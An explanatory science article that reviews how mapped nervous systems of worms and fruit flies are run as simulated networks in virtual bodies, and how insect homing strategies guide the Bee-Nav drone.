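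Both results can be true because Dvali and colleagues compared direct connections with the total effect of every route through the network. They also recorded only whether a connection existed, so a faint contact counted as much as a strong one. Suppose neuron A strongly excites B, B strongly excites C, and A has a weak synapse onto D. The wiring diagram connects A to B and D, but the atlas shows A affecting B and C. The modules can therefore differ even though every signal travelled along connections in the diagram. Creamer's model calculates these indirect effects. Multiplying by W once gives the effects across one synapse, and multiplying again gives the effects across two.

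Knowing the wiring also makes connection strengths much easier to find. 188 neurons could have 35,156 one-way connections between them, but the map used by Dvali and colleagues contains only 3,250. The map rules out more than 90 per cent of the possibilities, and recordings can supply the strengths of the rest. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* provides theoretical support for this. A model can use recordings from some neurons to predict the activity of others when it has the right wiring, but not without it.

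The success of Creamer's model does not show that wireless signals are unimportant. Any neuron in the worm can reach any other in at most four steps, so a fitted model could attribute a signal carried by neuropeptides to a chain of synapses. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling may be very important for an individual connection even if it accounts for a minority of signals overall. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, suggested testing the model on a part of the circuit that biologists understand well.

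Predicting how a motionless worm responds to a flash of light is also much easier than predicting what a free one will do. Atanas, Kim and colleagues found in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023) that some neurons' relationship to behaviour changes with the worm's internal state. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025), simulated neurons switch irregularly between patterns for forward and backward movement, much as real ones do. But the model relies on recordings of real worms for the input to these neurons, so it cannot yet predict what a worm will do in a new situation.

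### Measuring everything in the same worms

Haspel and 27 colleagues, including the bioengineer Edward Boyden, propose to collect the missing data on a large scale. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch, so that a flash activates about two neurons per animal, in different combinations. Fine channels would deliver temporarily paralysed worms to a microscope, ten at a time, for ten-second recordings. Researchers would then use a learning program to work out how each neuron's output depends on the neurons that influence it, and connect the results to a simulated body.

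The paper estimates that this would take 90,000 worms and 900,000 seconds of recording. That is 250 hours, although the paper gives it as 250 days. One set-up could handle about 50,000 worms a year. The estimate is uncertain because nobody yet knows how complicated the worm's neurons are.

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) stress that the recordings, wiring and molecular maps should come from the same animals. Existing data sets come from different worms, which makes it hard to connect a neuron's structure with its behaviour. Under their plan, researchers would stimulate and record a living worm's neurons, then preserve the worm and swell its tissue in a gel so that a light microscope could show the neurons' connections and key molecules. With enough worms, they could learn which molecular features make a synapse strong or weak.

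In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (March 2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues developed this into a proposal for a "compiler", a program that would estimate from a molecular map how each synapse and cell behaves, and how uncertain each estimate is. If it worked, researchers could simulate a circuit they had never recorded. The group acknowledges that the paired measurements needed to train it do not yet exist. They suggest an early test on the worm, where adding molecular detail would have to give better predictions than the known connectome alone.

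### Wiring without dynamics

For most of the past forty years, biologists knew a lot about how the worm's neurons were connected but very little about how their activity changed over time, and modellers guessed the rest. Their models could be made to crawl or flinch, but this was weak evidence that they worked like the animal. Researchers have since used the worm's wiring to drive a simulated fly's body, so a network can produce convincing movement even in the wrong animal's body. The wiring became far more useful once researchers could measure how living neurons affect one another, because they could use it to work out which connection strengths to look for.

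An engineer who wanted to copy the worm's nervous system would therefore need both kinds of knowledge, but one who only wanted a machine that crawls could design the rhythm directly, as OpenWorm's programmers did. Neither approach would automatically give the machine the worm's ability to learn. Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their plan because it takes longer than their recordings last. *Whole Brain Emulation* describes a test of learning in which researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same signal in opposite ways, scan them, and see whether the simulated worms keep the difference. Nobody can run that test yet, because a scan can't be used to determine the strengths of an individual worm's connections.

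## The fruit fly: a mapped nervous system in a simulated body

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* walks, flies, grooms itself and learns which smells to avoid. It has about 160,000 neurons, more than 500 times as many as the roundworm. Biologists have mapped the connections between nearly all of them, and other groups have built detailed physics simulations of the fly's body. A researcher can therefore run the wiring diagram as a network, attach it to a simulated body and watch how the simulated fly behaves. Several groups did this in 2026, and two of them disagree about how much of the behaviour came from the wiring.

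### Three maps

FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, came out in 2024. It maps more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in the brain of one female. According to Mineault (2026), *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, correcting the automatic tracing took 33 person-years. FlyWire leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord and contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings.

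Two newer maps include both the brain and the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), which comes from another female. The team cut her nervous system into 7,010 slices and imaged each one with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and 155 proofreaders corrected its mistakes. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes MaleCNS, which covers 166,691 neurons in a male.

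Neither map captures every connection, because many synapses lie on fine branches that nobody has yet traced back to a cell. Researchers can identify both the sending and the receiving neuron for only 18 per cent of the synapses in BANC and 40 per cent in MaleCNS. The synapses counted between two neurons are therefore a sample, and counts from different maps can't be compared directly. Another program uses the appearance of each synapse to predict which neurotransmitter the neuron releases, and therefore whether it probably excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

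### Running a wiring diagram

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire into a working network. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, leaks charge and sends a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold. Two equations describe it:

τₘ × dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

τₛ × dg/dt = −g

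Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. The term in brackets pulls the voltage back towards rest, while g pushes it away. The constants τₘ (20 milliseconds) and τₛ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron sends a spike, returns to rest and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike arrives at each neuron downstream 1.8 milliseconds later and changes its g by a fixed weight:

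weight = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same moment. All the neurons have the same properties, and none fires until the researcher stimulates some of them. Shiu and colleagues took all the numbers from earlier fly research except the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that the taste of sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

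This neuron, called MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection weights, it responded in one simulation out of 100. Since they had set the constant with this response in mind, their predictions about other neurons are a better test of the model. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did four of the 95 types it predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no extension for every type would have been right about 92.

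Some of the other predictions were harder to guess. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding, except when the sugar is strong. Biologists had thought that these neurons attract flies to food, but experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. The model also correctly identified the known neurons in the circuit that a fly uses to clean its antennae, although this circuit had not been used to set the constant. Of 164 predictions in total, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. The figure was 84 per cent without the screen of 106 types, most of which did nothing.

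The errors mostly involved things the model leaves out. One type of neuron, Phantom, triggers feeding in living flies, probably by inhibiting a cell that inhibits the feeding circuit. No neuron in the model is active to begin with, so inhibiting one has no effect, and the model predicted that Phantom would do nothing. Another type, Usnea, appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

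This is a much better record than that of the wiring-based worm simulation, but that simulation was tested on the size of the response between every pair of neurons in the head, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron takes part in a short, strong pathway from a sense organ to a muscle.

### Fifteen pathways with known jobs

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied the same method to BANC in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, keeping Shiu's constants and training nothing. Before they attached a body, they chose 15 pathways whose function biologists know from living flies. They wrote down in advance what would count as success, then stimulated the start of each pathway and recorded the response at its end. Each effect also had to disappear in a rewired copy of the network.

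Seven pathways passed, four gave partial results, and four failed. In those that passed, sugar activated MN9, and bitter tastes suppressed it. Two combinations of visual neurons that detect approaching objects fired the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an escape jump. Two types of steering neuron sent more drive to the legs on their own side, and a grooming command activated the front legs. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the synapses onto its target.

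The network passed some of the tests only weakly. MN9 fired about twice a second in response to a sugar signal, compared with more than 90 times a second in the FlyWire model. The steering neurons met the written criterion, but in the simulated body more drive on one side turns the fly away from that side. In a living fly, the steering neuron DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the steps of the legs there. The simulated network was otherwise silent, so DNa02 had no leg activity to reduce. When Minnick and colleagues added a little random activity to every neuron, DNa02 reduced the drive on its own side, though the effect fell just short of their threshold.

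The pathway from the giant fibre to the jump muscle's motor neuron failed for another reason. BANC shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons, because the signal travels mainly through gap junctions, electrical links that the map does not record. The pathway worked once the team added a strong connection by hand.

### What scrambled networks can show

Null networks, the scrambled copies that the worm researchers also used, test whether a lifelike result depends on the fly's real wiring. How to interpret the test depends on what the scrambling leaves intact. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), published a month after Minnick and colleagues' paper, used five kinds of null network on both BANC and MaleCNS, all of which preserve each neuron's sign and total output.

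| Null network | What changes | If a function survives, it does not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The targets of connections, across the whole nervous system | Which neurons connect to which |
| R1 | Targets within a broad class, such as interneurons on the left of the nerve cord | Which members of a class connect |
| R2 | Targets within a cell type | Which individual cells of a type connect |
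| R2seg | Targets within a cell type and the same leg segment | Which individual cells connect, provided each leg keeps its own |
| W | The synapse counts, among each neuron's existing connections | How strong each connection is |

Feeding failed in R0 and R1 and nearly failed in W, but MN9 kept its normal rate in every R2 network. Feeding depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but the cells within a type are interchangeable. For this behaviour, an engineer could work from a map of types, of which Berg and colleagues count 11,691, instead of a map of individual neurons. But a reflex in the leg joints, described below, weakened or vanished under R2, at least with the more realistic artificial muscles.

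Muñoz Arias made only five networks for most kinds of scrambling, and counted a function as dependent on the wiring if the real network scored higher or lower than all five. The real network would be the highest or lowest of the six one time in three by chance alone, so he relies on results that agree across several kinds of scrambling and both maps. One of his conclusions still seems too strong. He lists the take-off signal in MaleCNS among the functions that need the real wiring, but the signal survived in every R2 and W network, so it can depend only on coarser features of the map.

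### Reflexes, but no walking

Muñoz Arias worked with the AI coding assistant Claude Code to connect both maps to simulated senses, muscles and bodies. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs with each map. When he pushed a leg joint, sensors in the leg activated the motor neurons that resist the push. When an object loomed on one side of the MaleCNS fly, the giant fibre on that side fired, but the BANC fly never produced a take-off signal.

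The leg circuits also produced a stepping rhythm, but only after he changed the model. With spiking neurons, at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs showed any rhythm. He then used a model in which each neuron's firing rate varies smoothly, and gave it a steady command to walk. On average, 5.25 of the six leg circuits oscillated in MaleCNS, and three of the six in BANC.

The rhythms did not produce walking. With six legs on the ground, the fly stepped with one or two at a time and tipped over. It could not stand up either. Its body stayed under 0.9 millimetres high, the height of a limp fly's, while a standing fly's is at least 1.1 millimetres. Flight also failed, although spikes from the motor neurons could drive an artificial wing muscle, and certain neurons descending from the brain controlled its power and the direction of turning. When free to move, the fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter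 of a second.

To get further, Muñoz Arias had to substitute a ready-made walking program from NeuroMechFly, the simulated body that Minnick and colleagues also used, and a flight controller that another group had trained. The connectome could then supply the commands. For instance, one of its neurons turned the flying body at about 400 degrees a second.

He suggests several reasons why coordination did not appear. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection. The model has almost no gap junctions and none of the chemicals that change how circuits behave. The simulated body may also be wrong, since it stops rotating much sooner than a real fly's. The experiments do not show which of these matters most.

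The anatomy of BANC suggests why reflexes should be the easier part. Bates and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron influences every other and found that motor neurons respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body. These connections form many short loops, which are linked by longer pathways. In a simulation, a short loop works if a few connections have roughly the right strength, but coordinating six legs requires many connections to be right at once. Even the short loops need checking in living animals. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* notes that researchers have already found mismatches between anatomy and function in flies and worms.

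For robot builders, the most useful experiment in *The cyborg fly* may be Muñoz Arias's replacement of the muscles. He tested each map with 20 arrangements of springs, artificial muscles and geared electric motors. The joint reflex worked with all 20 in MaleCNS and 19 in BANC. The test was fairly lenient, requiring a joint to move only about 10 per cent less with its motors on than with them off. Even so, it showed that a reflex taken from an insect's wiring diagram did not depend on insect muscle. Walking speed did vary, from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on how quickly the motor or muscle responded. In those tests the walking program moved the legs, and the connectome only supplied the command to start. Insect-inspired robots usually start from an engineered gait too.

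The two maps also differed. The MaleCNS fly backed away when an antenna was touched, but the BANC fly did not. Some of the differences come from gaps in the data, such as missing cell labels for most of BANC's left eye. Others come from measured connections, such as a pathway from the fly's balance organs to its main flight muscles that is 4 to 20 times stronger in MaleCNS. With one animal of each sex, nobody can tell whether such a difference reflects sex, individual variation or tracing errors, and an engineer who copied either map would copy its quirks too.

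### What steered the fly to the food?

The two studies disagree about navigation. Minnick and colleagues put their BANC network into NeuroMechFly's body and released it in nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. Across 20 simulated flies, the measured wiring reached 95 per cent of the sources, while a network scrambled as in R0 reached 18 per cent. Minnick and colleagues concluded that the measured wiring produces the navigation.

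But the network did not move the legs directly. NeuroMechFly's walking program produced the steps, and the firing of the leg motor neurons set how large they were. A hand-written rule did the steering. It shortened the steps on the side where the odour was stronger, so that the fly turned that way, by multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × e × v

Here e, between 0 and 1, measures the difference in odour between left and right. The valence, v, comes from the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies learn about smells. Some of its output neurons make a fly approach an odour and others make it avoid the odour. The valence is the activity of the first group minus that of the second, divided by a constant. If it is negative, the rule turns the fly away from the odour.

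Muñoz Arias rebuilt this arrangement and tested its parts separately. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Original study | Rebuild | Rebuild with the valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Scrambled wiring (R0) | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Real wiring, steering rule off | not tested | 1.9 | not applicable |
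| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | not applicable |

Without the rule, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the valence fixed, scrambled and damaged networks found as much food as the real one. In this set-up, the navigation came from the rule, and the network contributed little more than one number.

The fly in Muñoz Arias's rebuild reached 71 per cent of the sources instead of 95, which missed the standard he had set for a faithful copy, and he had to guess some details, such as the layout of the arenas. But results from the original study support his reading. When Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence in a smaller arena, the fly with a disabled mushroom body reached every source again, and the scrambled one reached 2.55 out of 3. They acknowledge that this does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

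Two other details of the original study support the same conclusion. The rule took the difference in odour directly from the arena, so the information needed for steering never had to pass through the brain. The output neurons of the mushroom body also fired at nearly the same average rate in all 180 runs with the real wiring, between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per time step, so replacing that rate with a constant would have worked almost as well.

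The real wiring produced a much higher valence than the scrambled wiring, 1.41 against 0.11. This difference comes from the fly's connections, but it is a modest finding. Of the 104 output neurons, 75 count towards approach and 25 towards avoidance, so almost any strong activity in the mushroom body will give a positive valence. Scrambling left the mushroom body nearly silent. The scores therefore mainly show whether that region was active, and they don't establish that it computed the food's location.

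Muñoz Arias also tried navigation without the hand-written rule, letting descending neurons steer the walking program. The BANC fly reached 5.0 sources and the MaleCNS fly 3.9. When he replayed the same movements from a different starting direction with the senses disconnected, the flies did about as well, so they had not been following the smell.

The two studies agree on most other points. In both models, sugar on the mouthparts activates MN9 but sugar on the feet does not, although real flies respond to sugar in either place. Both studies had to add the missing electrical connections for the escape jump by hand. Both found that the smell circuit keeps itself active when modelled exactly as mapped, because certain neurons that mostly excite their partners through gap junctions appear in the model as strong chemical exciters. Muñoz Arias removed those connections. Minnick and colleagues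 kept them for the navigation tests but weakened them for some of their work on learning.

That work shows why the repair matters. Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule in which a punishment signal weakens synapses from recently active neurons onto certain output neurons. After training, the odour's valence turned negative and none of the 20 simulated flies reached it, although all had before. But the flies avoided the odour just as much when they had been punished without it. About two-thirds of the mushroom body's input cells, the Kenyon cells, were firing even when there was no smell, so the rule weakened their synapses whether or not the odour was present. In living flies, only 5 to 10 per cent of these cells respond to an odour.

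When the team cut the faulty connections to 15 per cent of their strength, few Kenyon cells fired without an odour, and only simulated flies that had experienced the odour and punishment together learned to avoid the odour. The map supplied the synapses where learning takes place, but researchers who knew how real flies behave supplied the learning rule, the punishment signal and the corrected strengths.

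### Training a network with the fly's wiring

An engineer could use the fly's wiring as the layout of a network that learns, rather than try to simulate the fly faithfully. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a controller of this kind, FlyGM, which keeps the connections in FlyWire fixed and trains nearly everything else.

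Each neuron in FlyGM holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. A trained encoder first compresses 1,253 sensory values, including joint angles, touch and two small camera images, and passes the result to the sensory neurons. Every neuron then adds up the numbers held by the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count and sign:

M = W × H

H is the current state of all the neurons, W is the wiring, and M is the total input to each neuron. A small trained network, the same for every neuron, turns this input into the neuron's new state. The network also uses a few trained numbers specific to each neuron, which make up for properties the map does not record. A trained decoder then converts the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the simulated body.

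Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to imitate an existing walking controller, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to a rewired version in which each neuron kept its number of connections, a random network with the same total number of neurons and connections, and an ordinary layered network. The table gives the average error in the direction the fly faced, in degrees. The sharpest turn required more than one full rotation per second.

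| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

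The full version of FlyGM did better than the rewired, random and layered networks in every test, and it learned faster during the imitation stage. The comparison with the rewired and random networks is not quite fair, because all their connections had equal strength. In the fairer comparison, shown in the second row, the fly wiring's advantage over the rewired network on the sharp turn falls from about 5.3 degrees to 2.6. It almost disappears, at 13.43 degrees against 13.55, if neurons of the same broad class also have to share their trained numbers. But on straight paths the advantage remains after these changes, which suggests that the pattern of connections does help.

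Some of the biology in FlyGM is also wrong. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as an excitatory neurotransmitter, as it usually is in vertebrates, but in the fly's brain it often inhibits. Shiu and colleagues and Minnick and colleagues both count it as inhibitory, and recordings from the fly's smell circuit support them. Jin and colleagues also treat histamine as excitatory, while Minnick and colleagues count it as inhibitory. Many connections in FlyGM therefore probably have the wrong sign. Training may partly correct this, because a neuron in the model can learn to pass on negative numbers. Adding the signs and synapse counts still improved the sharp turn, but Jin and colleagues added both at once, so their results do not show whether the signs helped or whether correct signs would help more.

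The controller does not model how a fly walks, because FlyWire lacks the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that drive the legs. The trained decoder has to take the cord's place. FlyGM offers engineers a layout that seems to make learning easier but needs more memory and runs more slowly than an ordinary network. Walking does not require this layout, since the controller that FlyGM learned to imitate was itself an ordinary layered network.

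### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In the spring of 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly and said that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join a published connectome, a model of part of the visual system and NeuroMechFly's body. Muñoz Arias instead describes the link as a few descending neurons that the company chose by hand. Eon had not published the details. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network trained in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, the first author of the 2024 brain model and now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

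Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd version of the same idea. eLife published it with reviews in August. They put the wiring of the 302 neurons of a roundworm, which has no legs, into the fly's body. They left the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train ordinary artificial networks that connected it to the fly's senses and legs. The fly walked realistically.

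The experiment shows that a body moving like the animal does not prove that the connectome is controlling it properly. If the networks around the connectome can learn, they may be doing most of the controlling. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. Engineers already use such networks in a method called reservoir computing, in which a fixed network produces a varied mix of signals and only the output stage learns to select the useful ones.

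One of eLife's reviewers pointed out that the group had not tested this suggestion by replacing the worm's network with a random or scrambled one. Two of the reviewers added that worms crawl with a rhythmic motion, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a rhythm that the decoder adapted to six legs. One of them expected that navigating by sight would be harder to produce with a worm's connectome. The sphinx therefore does not show how much the worm's wiring contributed, or whether the method would work for behaviour that is not rhythmic.

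It also does not refute the studies that involved no training, or settle the case of FlyGM. Shiu and colleagues had no decoder to train, and neither did Muñoz Arias in his tests of feeding and the joint reflex. For FlyGM, Jin and colleagues compared the fly's wiring with scrambled and random networks under the same training and found a difference. This is evidence that the wiring helps a network learn to walk, but a real fly may not use its wiring the way FlyGM learned to.

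Similar doubts apply to demonstrations that spread on social media after MaleCNS was released, which appeared to show fly connectomes playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the ones whose code he could find. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs. Other projects placed a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections, so that the fly's wiring was "beside the point". He welcomed the public interest, but wrote that getting an intact connectome to work all the way from sensing to movement "remains a research-grade problem".

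## Honeybees and desert ants: finding the way home

The simulated fly found its food using a steering rule that researchers wrote by hand. Biologists have worked out much of the method that insects themselves use to get home, and engineers have built it into robots that work outdoors.

A honeybee can forage several kilometres from its hive and then fly back in an almost straight line, even after a long and winding outward trip. Desert ants do the same on foot. Both begin the return by path integration, keeping track of the way home by adding up the directions and distances travelled. As they get close, they rely increasingly on view memory, their memory of what the nest's surroundings look like. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) used this strategy-level knowledge to develop Bee-Nav, a method that brought a small drone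 back to within half a metre of its starting point.

### Path integration

Suppose a bee flies 100 metres east, 60 metres north and 20 metres west. To keep track of its position, it needs only two running totals, one for how far east or west it has gone and one for how far north or south.

| Leg | Metres east | Metres north |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m east | 100 | 0 |
| 60 m north | 0 | 60 |
| 20 m west | −20 | 0 |
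| Total | 80 | 60 |

The bee has flown 180 metres and is now 80 metres east and 60 metres north of the hive. Reversing both directions gives the home vector, 80 metres west and 60 metres south. Its length is √(80² + 60²) = 100 metres, and it points about 37 degrees south of west.

A small error of direction can make an insect miss its home. If the bee's sense of direction slips by 5 degrees just before it flies the 100 metres home, it will stop almost 9 metres from the hive. From a kilometre away, the same slip would leave it 87 metres off. Only an error that changes during the journey, called drift, has this effect, because a constant error skews the outward and homeward journeys equally. Insects limit drift by reading their heading from the sky, for example from the polarisation of its light.

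The central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, tracks the insect's heading and probably keeps the running total as well. In models of this circuit, a ring of cells shares the total. Each cell has a preferred direction, θ. When the insect travels a distance d in direction φ, the cell's activity changes by

d × cos(θ − φ)

After the three legs above, the cell tuned to east has a value of 80, the cell tuned to north has 60, and the cell tuned to north-east has 99. Comparing the cells around the ring gives the direction and distance of the hive.

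Ou and colleagues consider path integration well understood, down to the level of neurons. Its limits are less certain. Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* that real cells have a maximum firing rate, so a long enough journey should fill up the memory. Experiments on one species of desert ant fit this idea, because the ants' uncertainty grew with the length of the home vector rather than with the total distance walked. Other causes could produce the same pattern.

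### View memory

Even a good path integrator will often miss a hive entrance, so the insect also needs a method whose accuracy does not depend on how far it has travelled. Honeybees make one or more short learning flights around the hive before they first go foraging. Desert ants make learning walks, stopping now and then to turn on the spot and look around.

A remembered scene can reveal the way home because landmarks stay where they are. For an animal that knows which way it is facing, one landmark is enough:

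way home = (animal to landmark) − (home to landmark)

Suppose a tree stands 3 metres east and 3 metres north of the nest, and an ant sees it 5 metres to the east and 1 metre to the north. Subtracting the first position from the second gives the way home, 2 metres east and 2 metres south. Without a compass, the ant could judge its distance from a single round tree but not which side of the tree it was on. Two trees that look different would solve the problem. Hills on the horizon help the animal find direction, but they hardly shift as it moves, so it also needs nearby landmarks to work out its position. In the supplement to their paper, Ou and colleagues trained a very simple network on the one-tree case with a compass, and the trained weights carried out exactly this subtraction.

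Biologists are less sure how insects do it. In many models, the mushroom body stores memories of views, learning them much as it learns smells. Each view activates a small, distinctive set of Kenyon cells, and learning weakens their synapses, so a familiar view produces a weak response. The insect can then steer by comparing how familiar the scene looks in different directions. Biologists know less about how living insects combine this memory with path integration.

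### Earlier robots

Sahabot 2, a ground robot that navigated in the desert, was built to combine path integration with view memory, but its makers tested the two methods in separate experiments, published in 2000. AntBot, a six-legged robot from 2019, found its way home outdoors by path integration, using a polarised-light sensor as its compass. In 2020 Jan Stankiewicz and Barbara Webb put a model of the central complex on a flying robot, whose position estimate drifted by only about 1.5 metres per 100 metres. Antcar, a small robot car from 2025, relied on view memory, using a model of the mushroom body to return by sight from up to 18 metres away.

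These machines were much heavier than the animals they imitated. According to Misiek and colleagues, Sahabot weighed about 8 kilograms and AntBot 2.3 kilograms, while a desert ant weighs a few milligrams.

### How Bee-Nav works

The Bee-Nav drone carries a 360-degree camera and a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. A small sensor and a laser pointing at the ground measure its speed and height, and a gyroscope measures its turns. The researchers switched off its magnetic sensor, so it has no compass.

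The drone first makes a learning flight, looping outwards from home and taking panoramic pictures. In the smaller test areas it stopped at 36 points, which in the smallest area were all within about 2.5 metres of home. At each point, the drone gets its position relative to home, p, and its heading from path integration. The training target for that picture is the vector back to home, −p, rotated to be relative to the drone's heading. For example, if the drone is 3 metres north of home and facing east, the target is "3 metres to the right".

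A small convolutional network then learns to turn each panoramic picture into its target, a home vector made up of two numbers. Because the picture covers the full circle, the training program can shift it sideways to show what the drone would have seen facing another way. Rotating 36 pictures in steps of one degree gives 12,960 training examples, and nobody has to label any of them.

After this the drone can go off and do its work, with path integration running. To return, it flies straight to where path integration places home. There it switches to the network, which estimates the home vector from a new picture. The drone turns in that direction and moves forward by

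step = 0.13 × estimated distance + 0.1 metres

If the estimate is 5 metres, the drone moves 0.75 metres, takes another picture and repeats the process. The estimates can be rough, since a short step in a direction less than 90 degrees off still generally brings the drone closer. In an indoor arena, most errors were below 40 degrees.

### How large an area must the drone learn?

The method fails if path integration leaves the drone somewhere the network cannot recognise. Ou and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 search flights, each with three minutes of outward travel at 2 metres a second, and gave the simulated drone the same amount of drift as the real one. Without a compass, errors of heading pile up. The standard deviation of the error after t seconds was

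0.63° × √t

which comes to 6.3 degrees after 100 seconds. One circle around home contained 99 per cent of the points where the outward flights ended, and a smaller circle contained 99 per cent of the points where the returning drones stopped. The smaller circle covered 3.84 per cent of the area of the larger one.

That percentage makes the task sound easier than it is. Area grows with the square of distance, so the radius of the learned circle is still about a fifth of that of the whole flight area. The figure also depends heavily on how good the path integration is. With drift like that of Stankiewicz and Webb's robot, which had a compass, the learned area would shrink to 0.24 per cent. In the supplement, Ou and colleagues give rough estimates of 7.6 per cent for desert ants and 3.4 per cent for honeybees.

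### Results in the air

On real flights, success meant ending up within 0.5 metres of home.

| Place | Distance flown | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor halls and a tennis court | 30–110 m | 17 of 17 |
| Large open field, light wind | 200–330 m | 4 of 5 |
| Large open field, strong wind | 200–330 m | 2 of 4 |
| Large open field, longest flight | 600 m | 1 of 1 |

The longer flights succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but with only ten flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The 600-metre path was also winding, and the straight return was only about 150 metres.

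On the shorter flights, the drone used a network with 868 adjustable numbers (3.4 kilobytes). This network was not good enough on the open field, so the team used one with 10,820 numbers (42 kilobytes). They also had to lay a pole and two other large objects on the ground near home, because the natural landmarks were too far away. Strong wind made the drone lean by up to 30 degrees, which distorted its view, and glare from the sun caused further errors.

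Robots usually navigate by building a detailed map. When Ou and colleagues ran a popular mapping program in one of their indoor halls, the map took up about 600 megabytes, thousands of times the size of Bee-Nav's network and input picture combined. But a robot with a map can plan a route to any place on it, while Bee-Nav can only go home.

### How much biology did it need?

Ou and colleagues took the overall plan from insects. Their robot first learns the views around home, with path integration providing the training signal, then flies straight back and finishes by sight. Almost everything else is ordinary engineering. The team trained standard networks by standard methods, and for most of the experiments the training ran on a laptop after the learning flight.

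One of Nature's referees complained that this last fact was hard to find in the first version of the paper. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the team responded by also training networks on the drone's own computer, in one case during the learning flight itself. All 48 test flights in the indoor arena succeeded, whichever computer did the training, so the laptop was convenient but not necessary, at least in a small arena. The networks trained on the laptop took the shortest paths.

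The team did not copy the path of a honeybee's learning flight either, because bees often explore only some of the directions around the hive and the team wanted to cover all of them. They first tried a spiral, but on a spiral the same side of the drone always faces home, so the network could learn to rely on the position of the drone's own antenna in the picture. They solved this by borrowing the back-and-forth arcs that some wasps fly, though the reason the arcs helped may have nothing to do with wasps. In a bare arena, the average direction error was 6.7 degrees with the wasp-like pattern and 17.2 degrees with the spiral. Among plenty of landmarks, the spiral did slightly better.

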